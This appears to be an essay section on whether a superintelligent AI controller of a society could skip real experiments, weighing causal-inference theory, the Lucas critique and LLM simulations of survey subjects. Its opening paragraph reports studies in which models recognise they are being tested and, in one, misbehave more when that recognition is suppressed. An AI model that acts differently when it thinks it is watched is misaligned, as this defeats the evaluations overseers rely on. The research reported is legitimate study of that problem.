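AI models can also notice that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) found that the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. A model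 can suspect a test without mentioning it, so 13% is a minimum for how often it did. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that recognizing a test affected its behavior. Newer models may well be better at spotting tests.

### Subjects who did not notice or did not change

Wang and Yang estimate that the extra spending during Chinese trials came entirely from places whose leaders had a reasonable chance of promotion. Promotion prospects made almost no difference to how many experiments a city joined when the ministry in charge ran its own local offices, because city leaders had little influence over those experiments and got less credit for them.

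Site selection isn't always skewed either. Wang and Yang cite a study by Gechter and Meager, who found little bias in how J-PAL and another research organization, Innovations for Poverty Action, chose sites for trials of cash transfers and small loans.

Instacart's customers couldn't respond strategically to its price tests because they didn't know about them. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025) quotes a statement on the company's website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". The tests therefore probably recorded how people normally shop, at least until the report came out.

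## What reasoning and existing data can replace

Experiments can be slow and harmful, and people's reactions can spoil the results, so a controller gains a lot if it doesn't need to run them. A superintelligent controller, one that reasons far better than any person, might be able to work out the effects of its actions from what people already know.

### The dispute over "thinkism"

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls thinkism. He mocks a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders some by email and has advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly argues that even a vastly smarter mind couldn't discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because nobody has collected enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take months or years,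 however fast the experimenter thinks. He still expects AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no person would.

Part of the scenario has since come true. According to the Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz* (2025), Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of almost all 200 million known proteins. But AlphaFold2 learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and a protein's shape doesn't show everything the protein does in a living body.

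Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI could kill everyone, defend the power of reasoning in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They agree that a fast thinker must sometimes wait for results. In their analogy, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

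But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a good reasoner to look for ways to shorten the remaining hour or learn more from it, too. It could find a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. People already do this when experiments are expensive. Engineers test software constantly, but they plan space probes with great care and fit as many instruments on board as they can.

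Simulation is another possible substitute. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Timothy B. Lee accepts that it works for chess, where the simulated game is the real game, and for some simple mechanical tasks. A robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation could solve a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. Lee argues that for harder tasks, people need a lot of real data before they can build an accurate simulator. By 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 billion simulated miles, but it relied on real driving to improve the simulator and check its accuracy. Its cars still had trouble with police officers directing traffic, partly because simulating an officer requires simulating the officer's thinking. Waymo's driverless service didn't yet use freeways when Lee wrote, but it does now, so some of these limits are temporary.

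Lee's rocket example is harder to answer. A simulator has to leave out most details, and engineers need to know how rockets fail to decide which details matter. If nobody has thought of a particular failure, probably neither the simulator nor the design will account for it.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds that much of the data an AI would need for running human affairs doesn't exist. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. People reveal many of their preferences only when they get an actual offer, so a simulator can't contain those preferences in advance. Reed admits that this is partly a guess, and concludes that AI will have to learn by working throughout the economy. That would produce data, but if the AI set every price in response to demand, its records would have the same defect as the thermostat's log.

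### Choosing tests well

How many tests reasoning can save depends on whether the competing hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose a controller has a million hypotheses and can run error-free yes-or-no tests. If each test splits the remaining hypotheses in half, 20 tests are enough to find the correct one, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Checking one hypothesis at a time might take 999,999 tests.

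The controller could run the 20 tests at the same time. It could give each hypothesis a 20-digit binary number and design each test to reveal one digit of the correct hypothesis's number. If each test takes a year and the tests don't disturb one another, the controller would have its answer after one year instead of 20. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares if suitable tests exist.

Noise raises the number of tests needed, even for a perfect reasoner. Finding the right hypothesis takes about 38 well-chosen tests if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and nearly 700 if the chance is 40%. For this reason, the advertising experiments that Lewis and Rao studied needed millions of people to answer a simple question.

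Sometimes existing records already contain the data needed to test a theory. Einstein completed general relativity in late 1915, and astronomers tested it during a 1919 eclipse by measuring how the sun bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need the eclipse, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The two theories made different predictions about Mercury, so old observations could help decide between them.

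The log of the heated room contains no such deciding observation. Many pairs of weather and heating effects fit it perfectly, and reasoning cannot rule any of them out, although a single probe could if there were no noise. A preference for simple explanations would make things worse, because the simplest explanation of the log is that neither weather nor heating has any effect, which is false.

A controller can sometimes act without knowing which hypothesis is right. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In the heated room, the controller's usual rule works under every pair of effects that fits the log. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies this kind of agreement between models that fit the same history. But once the occupants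 want a warmer room, the right action depends on which pair is correct. The controller could try more heating and reverse it if the room got colder, but that would be an experiment.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that the heated room is typical in this respect. They describe a system by its mechanisms, each of which sets one variable based on other variables and on unobserved background factors. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions about the system into three layers:

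| Layer | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Seeing | Do people who take aspirin have fewer headaches? |
| Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Imagining | My headache went away after I took aspirin. Would it have gone away anyway? |

According to their causal hierarchy theorem, the answers at one layer almost never determine all the answers at the next. "Almost never" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because every system has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some action. More data of the same kind or more computing power can't close this gap.

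In one of their examples, half the patients get a treatment, and half of each group recovers. The records therefore contain four equally common kinds of patient. The last two columns show what would happen to each kind under treatment, according to two models.

| Got the treatment? | Recovered? | Recovers if treated, model A | Recovers if treated, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes |
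| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In model A, the treatment does nothing, so 50% of patients would recover if everyone got it. In model B, 75% would recover, because the treatment would cure exactly those patients who now go untreated and stay ill. Both models produce the same records, however many patients there are.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves that, for one family of systems with n variables, someone with unlimited observations still needs extra bits proportional to n² to describe the effects of actions. Ten times as many variables means about 100 times as many missing bits, and a yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit. This family is a worst case, and many real systems have simpler structures that need fewer tests.

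The theorem applies to a reasoner who has only passive observations and makes no assumptions about how the system works. A real superintelligent controller would also have the results of every published experiment and a great deal of general knowledge, so the theorem doesn't prove that it would need new experiments.

### How background knowledge fills the gap

An engineer who knows the heater's output and how quickly the walls lose heat can calculate, without touching the controls, that a unit of heating adds two degrees. The calculation uses the results of earlier experiments on other heaters and walls instead of a new probe. Bareinboim and colleagues note that where scientists have worked out the underlying mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics and parts of molecular biology, they can simulate any action.

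Sometimes much less knowledge is enough. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and a drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which most resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if doctors treated everyone, 25% would survive, and if they treated nobody, 40% would. About 44% survive under the doctors' current practice, which is better than either alternative, but the resulting records make the drug look good for everyone.

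Someone who knows that blood pressure is the only relevant thing the doctors respond to can correct the records without an experiment, by comparing treated and untreated patients separately at each level of blood pressure:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76% | 2% | 31% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

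The correction works only because the doctors depart from their usual practice in 10% of cases. If they always followed it, the records would contain no untreated patients with high blood pressure to compare with the treated ones, a problem called lack of overlap.

The records can't confirm the assumption about the doctors. Bareinboim and colleagues construct another model that produces the same records even though the drug has no effect, because hidden factors influence both the prescriptions and survival. Support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from asking the doctors how they decide. A good reasoner would think to ask them, and asking is much cheaper than a trial.

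Bareinboim (2025) describes a general procedure for determining whether a set of assumptions and the available data are enough to answer a causal question. Sometimes they aren't enough. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) derives conditions under which health records can't separate patients' biology from the way hospitals care for them.

### Old records and the Lucas critique

Records from before a controller took over may contain the variation that its own records lack. Before the room had an automatic controller, its occupants might have turned the heating up and down on a whim. A government that now runs 40 regions the same way may have records from when each region set its own policy. Those regions were partly responding to their own conditions, but they at least responded differently.

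This evidence becomes less useful as the system changes. Suppose we estimate from old records that the effect of a unit of heating is 2 degrees, with a standard error of 0.1, and that the effect drifts at random by about 0.1 degrees a year as people replace windows and move furniture. After 25 years the standard error is √(0.1² + 25 × 0.1²), or about 0.51, so the true effect could easily be anywhere from 1 to 3 degrees. Even unlimited old records would reduce the standard error only to 0.50.

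In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas observed that economic forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947 and kept adjusting their models to fit the latest errors. This worked well for short-term forecasts, but Lucas thought many of the changes they were adjusting for weren't random. People base their decisions partly on the policies they expect, so if the government changes its policy, they change their behavior, and relationships estimated under the old policy no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

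Suppose output rises half a percent above its trend for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. People expect 2%, and inflation varies at random around that figure. In the records, output is 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in years with no inflation. If a government relied on these records and kept inflation at 4% to raise output permanently, people would come to expect 4% and output would return to its trend. The old data were accurate, and they would have stayed useful for forecasting if the government had not changed its policy.

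Lucas also used the example of a tax credit for firms that buy machines to show that the error can be large. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the interest rate is 14%. Owning the machine for a year then costs $29. A permanent 10% credit cuts the price of machines to $90 and the yearly cost to $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If the credit lasts only this year, a firm pays $90 now for a machine that will be worth $85 next year, when new ones cost $100 again. Including interest, the yearly cost is $17.60, a saving of $11.40. The temporary credit is therefore nearly four times as strong an incentive to buy now.

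Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect implied by a standard study, because the study treated credits as permanent. He expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat lower figure. In Chemla and Hennessy's model of corporate tax cuts, by contrast, a temporary change has a weaker effect than a permanent one.

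Under the Lucas critique, a controller can still learn something from history. If the government follows a fixed rule that people understand, economists can study how behavior changed under earlier rules and try to predict the response to a new one. Lucas thought no conceivable future model could predict the response to arbitrary, unannounced decisions, and concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond have to take those citizens into their confidence. This conflicts with the case for hiding tests, because people's response to a permanent policy they don't understand is harder to predict from past behavior.

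A superintelligent controller might try to get around this by simulating what people will come to believe, but it would have to check its simulations against real people.

### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Reasoning can replace field data completely in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day.

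According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no measurements that could be wrong or out of date. More examples wouldn't have helped. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* quotes the Clay Mathematics Institute as saying that the hypothesis had already been confirmed for the first 10 trillion cases. The axioms already implied the answer, and only the reasoning to derive it was missing.

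AI has also shortened the search for new drugs, but the drugs still need trials. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), AI identified the drug's target protein and designed the molecule. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* describes an earlier 12-week trial with 71 patients. According to the same article, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group taking 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. The next trial will include 320 patients at 47 centers in China.

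In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first of these patients had received a dose. Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial if all goes well. If a superintelligent AI did everything else instantly, including finding patients and reviewing results, the process would still take a year, so it would be at most three to four times as fast. Only a reliable surrogate for the 52-week result could save more time.

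The trial doesn't prove that the drug's effects were unpredictable. Regulators would require it even if an AI had already predicted those effects correctly, and the AI that designed rentosertib was far from superintelligent. A much better model of the human body might one day make some trials unnecessary, as AlphaFold2 did for many measurements of protein structure.

Solving the Riemann hypothesis is therefore poor evidence that an AI could run a society without experiments. Nobody can derive the effect of a new tax from axioms, because it depends on facts about particular people and firms, just as a drug's effect depends on facts about the patient. Societies are in some ways harder to study than patients, because people react to what a regulator may decide next year, and a policy usually can't be tested against a placebo as a drug can.

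Governments have kept records of taxes, prices and wages for centuries, under many different policies, whereas a new molecule has no such history. A superintelligent controller could probably learn much more from those records than economists have, and skip experiments whose answers are already in them. The records would help least with policies that nobody has tried, and a controller much smarter than its predecessors would probably invent many of those.

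## How well simulations predict real experiments

A controller could ask an AI language model how people would react to something new. The usual method is to tell the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and then show it a message or a price. The controller repeats this for many invented people, shows some of them a different version, and compares the answers as if they came from a real trial.

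*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's predictions on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The later journal version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and also adds 15 very large studies with 606 effects. Correlations were lower in these larger studies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The larger studies included field experiments, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*.

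### Direction and size

GPT-4 also overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. A correlation doesn't show this, because it stays the same if every prediction doubles. Suppose one message raises the vaccination rate by 1 point and another by 2, and the model predicts 2 and 4. A controller that relies on these predictions will pick the better message. But if a campaign has to add 3 points to be worth its cost, the controller will run the second message even though it adds only 2.

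*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compared GPT-4 with a baseline that always predicts no effect, using 156 comparisons from the same experiments. GPT-4's squared error was only 10% lower. Predictions that exaggerate effects score poorly on this measure, since predicting twice the true effect gives the same error as predicting zero. Multiplying all of GPT-4's predictions by a single factor, estimated from the other experiments, raised the improvement to 66%. Its predictions were therefore quite informative, but only after they were shrunk by an amount estimated from real experiments.

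Shao and colleagues also counted how often each method demonstrably came within 0.2 standard deviations of the real effect. GPT-4 did so in 58 comparisons, and always guessing zero did so in 72. Many real effects are small, so a simulator can agree with most experiments by this measure without responding to the treatment. The 16 comparisons where GPT-4 succeeded and a guess of zero did not are better evidence for GPT-4, since a simulator that ignored the treatment would be expected to produce only one or two such comparisons.

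A correction that works for one model and topic may be wrong for another. Shao and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to simulate an experiment with 4,003 Americans, some of whom read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message raised participants' estimates of this support by 0.35 standard deviations, but it raised the simulated participants' estimates by only 0.07. Halving the predicted effect, as GPT-4's results would suggest, would have made the prediction less accurate.

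Simulations are especially poor at predicting what people do, as opposed to what they think. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a trial of 11 ways to encourage climate action. On a scale of 0 to 100, three small language models' predictions of the average effects were off by about 9 points, while those of simple regressions fitted to human data were off by about 4. Yet both methods were almost equally good at predicting individual answers.

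Simulated participants seemed to act on their beliefs more than real people do. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.39 among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.11 among real ones. Li and Ji also tried a natural way to tune a simulator before a trial, which is to choose the prompt that best reproduces the answers of people who received no treatment. This made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For one model, the error on action rose from 8 points to 44.

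### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person, based on what that person has said. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the twins reproduced answers to a general survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. In economic games the figure was 66%, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

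Toubia and colleagues (2025) published a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Twins built from it scored 88% on the same kind of measure but replicated only about half of the experimental effects.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and put the same questions to their twins. In the table, accuracy is one minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well a method distinguishes between people.

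| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model, with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model, with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model, with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means the twins' answers were off by about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The 500 answers barely improved accuracy, though they helped somewhat in telling people apart. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which Peng and colleagues note is roughly the error from asking ten people at random.

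The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were too rational as well, with near-perfect knowledge on factual questions that people often got wrong. Shao and colleagues had a similar problem when they simulated group discussions in which members had to pool 30 facts. An AI facilitator had helped human groups bring up 2.9 more facts. The groups simulated by Sonnet brought up 27.2 of the 30 without help, so a facilitator could have added at most 2.8. The simulated facilitator added 1.0.

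Better models haven't clearly fixed this. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found with any setup was 0.23. They also tried Centaur, a Llama model that Binz and colleagues (2025) trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts choices in such experiments well, but twins built on it did worse than those built on GPT. Peng and colleagues caution that the cause may be the older Llama model or the way they formatted the questions.

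Simulations of more recent surveys have had similar trouble. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to build simulated twins of respondents to three national polls from early 2026. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

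Training on experiments seems to help a model predict other experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on answers from a collection of 210 experiments with 400,491 participants. In studies it hadn't seen, its predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to the real one than the model's before this training (36% in the conference version). This is a gain in predicting answers, and Li and Ji found that predicting answers well is a weak guide to predicting effects well.

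### Whether the models had seen the results

If a model's training data included an experiment's result, the model may be reproducing that result rather than predicting it. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for this by separately analyzing studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of those studies, so memorization can't explain most of its success. Researchers have to redo the check for each new model, though, because those studies are now public.

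A model that remembers even a little about an outcome can seem better at forecasting than it is. If a forecast has squared error b and leaked information moves it a fraction w of the way to the truth, the squared error falls by b·w(2 − w), so moving it a tenth of the way removes 19% of the error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a direct test with two copies of a model, only one of which saw documents stating how real forecasting questions had turned out. That copy's advantage grew steadily with the number of such documents per question.

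Recognizing a study doesn't always help a model predict its result. Sonnet recognized the global warming experiment in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' checks, but it couldn't reproduce the 79% figure and still badly underestimated the effect on beliefs.

A model may also reproduce published findings better than it predicts how people behave. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to keep the preselected option) in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. A model's accuracy on famous experiments may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a policy that resembles none of them.

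### Why a simulated treatment is not a clean one

When a shop changes a price at random, the customers and the rival shops stay the same. A language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and its guesses can change with the price. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that this invalidates the comparison between prices. They gave GPT-4o-mini a price for each of 40 grocery products and asked it to guess other details. When the given price was higher, its guesses for what competing products cost and what the customer had paid last time were also higher.

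Suppose a $1 increase in a product's price lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, and a $1 increase in a rival's price raises that chance by 8. If the model assumes the rival's price rises by 75 cents for each dollar, the simulated drop is 10 − 6 = 4 points. Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers bought more as prices rose from low levels, and less only at higher prices. In a survey of about 1,000 real people with the same products, purchases fell as prices rose.

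The prompt "the price is $5" could mean that the price happens to be $5 (seeing) or that someone has set it to $5 (doing). A model trained on ordinary records will tend to interpret it as seeing. A model trained on the heated room's log would treat "the heating is at 5" as a sign of cold weather and predict a comfortable temperature. But if someone set the heating to 5 on a day that needed none, the room would be 10 degrees too warm.

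One possible remedy is to add more detail to the prompt, but simulated people give too much weight to whatever it mentions. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival drink, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. Adding personal traits to the prompt improved the predictions at first and then made them worse.

Gui and Toubia instead recommend telling the model about the experiment. Their prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that the customer doesn't know this. Participants in a real trial usually shouldn't know its design, but here the model is used as a forecaster. This prompt reduced errors for every model they tested, by between 1% and over 60%.

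Explaining the experiment to the model makes the question clear, but it doesn't ensure an accurate answer. For GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the average error in the chance of a purchase from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still too large to be of much use. Training the model on real survey results for other groups of products cut the error to 13 points, and adding the explanation cut it to 11, so most of the gain came from real experimental data. The explanation mattered more when Gui and Toubia mixed irrelevant Amazon shopping records into the training data. The error was then 23 points without any explanation and 12 when they explained the experiment in both training and testing.

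A lasting policy also differs from a random price. Customers who see a shop raise all its prices may reasonably conclude that its costs have gone up and that its rivals will follow. The controller has to decide which of these inferences to include in the forecast, but telling the model that the price is random excludes them all.

### Policies that nobody has tried

Predicting the response to an untried policy is harder than predicting the direction or size of a familiar kind of effect. The factor for shrinking GPT-4's predictions came from similar survey experiments, and there are no similar experiments for a new kind of policy.

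New policies also tend to combine things in new ways. A tax rebate might work well for homeowners and badly for tenants, or only alongside a cheap loan. Researchers call this an interaction. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. It also cites an accuracy of about 78% in predicting 276 field experiments in economics, but those experiments were already published, and the model may have been trained on them.

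### When the controller acts on its own forecast

Simulation is also harder for a dominant controller, because its simulated people must react to what the controller will do, and that depends on the simulation.

Suppose a city plans its bus service by simulating how many commuters will take the bus. It runs a full service if it expects at least 40% to do so, and a reduced one otherwise. In fact, 60% take the bus when the service is full and 20% when it is reduced. Forecasts of 60% and 20% would therefore both come true, because the first leads to a full service and the second to a reduced one. Both are consistent forecasts, meaning they remain correct after the controller, here the city, has acted on them.

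A city that happens to start from 20% will never find out that 60% was possible, just as the seller kept seeing results that seemed to confirm a wrong estimate.

Sometimes there is no consistent forecast. Suppose the city instead charges a toll whenever it expects more than half of commuters to drive, and that 70% drive without the toll and 30% with it. If the city forecasts 70%, it charges the toll and only 30% drive. If it forecasts 30%, it charges no toll and 70% drive. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's result implies that a consistent forecast does exist if the toll changes smoothly with the forecast and the share of commuters who drive changes smoothly with the toll.

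The controller can use the simulation to find a forecast that matches the response it produces, by using each simulated response as the next forecast until the number stops changing. For example, suppose a higher forecast leads to more buses, so that bus use is 4% plus 0.9 times the forecast. The forecast then settles at 4%/(1 − 0.9) = 40%.

The search can magnify small errors. If the simulator estimates the fixed part at 5% instead of 4%, the forecast becomes 50% instead of 40%. If the fixed part is correct but the simulator estimates the response to service at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the forecast becomes 20%. That response is a treatment effect, and simulators have misjudged such effects by a factor of two or more. Errors are magnified more as the response approaches 1, so a controller whose decisions strongly encourage the behavior it forecasts needs a far more accurate simulator than one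 with little influence.

One fixed policy can also have several possible outcomes. Depositors may leave their money in a bank if they expect others to do the same, and rush to withdraw it if they expect a rush. A good simulator could find both outcomes, but predicting which would occur requires information about what depositors believe about one another. A bank can't choose the better outcome the way a city can by committing to full bus service, because it can't choose its depositors' beliefs.

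### How many real experiments are still needed

A controller that relies on simulation needs some real trials to detect when the simulator has gone wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls the usual practice "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people in some studies, then use it to simulate others. If people or policies change in the meantime, the earlier match may no longer hold.

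Simulating more people can't make up for a small real trial. By Shao and colleagues' formula, confirming that even a perfect simulator is within 0.1 standard deviations of the truth requires a trial with more than about 540 people in each of two groups. Confirming that it is within 0.2 standard deviations requires about 136 per group.

No fixed share of randomized decisions is enough for every controller. Suppose the simulator is wrong by 0.1 standard deviations on 5% of policies. By the rule of thumb from Kohavi and colleagues, a trial with 1,600 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting such an error. Each randomly chosen trial therefore has a 4% chance of exposing a failure. By the rule of three, the controller needs about 3/0.04 = 75 trials, with 240,000 people in total, to be 95% sure of exposing at least one. It should also expect three or four false alarms, so it would have to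 repeat any trial that showed an error.

Those 75 trials are 7.5% of a year's decisions for a controller that makes 1,000 a year, but less than 0.1% for one that makes 100,000. If the simulator fails on only 1% of policies, the number rises to 375. Smaller errors take much larger experiments to detect. In Lewis and Rao's typical advertising campaign, the effect that mattered was about 0.005 standard deviations, and detecting an error of that size would take 640,000 people per group.

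The controller should choose which policies to check at random, for the same reason that the IRS audits some tax returns at random. It should sample new kinds of policy separately, because a simulator could be right about thousands of routine price changes and wrong about most new taxes. Some trials should also test policies with large effects, because a simulator that always predicted no effect would pass many trials of policies with small effects.

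These numbers apply only if each trial can assign individuals to groups. Testing how a whole city responds to a full bus service requires assigning whole cities instead, and a controller with 40 cities can't run 75 such trials at once.
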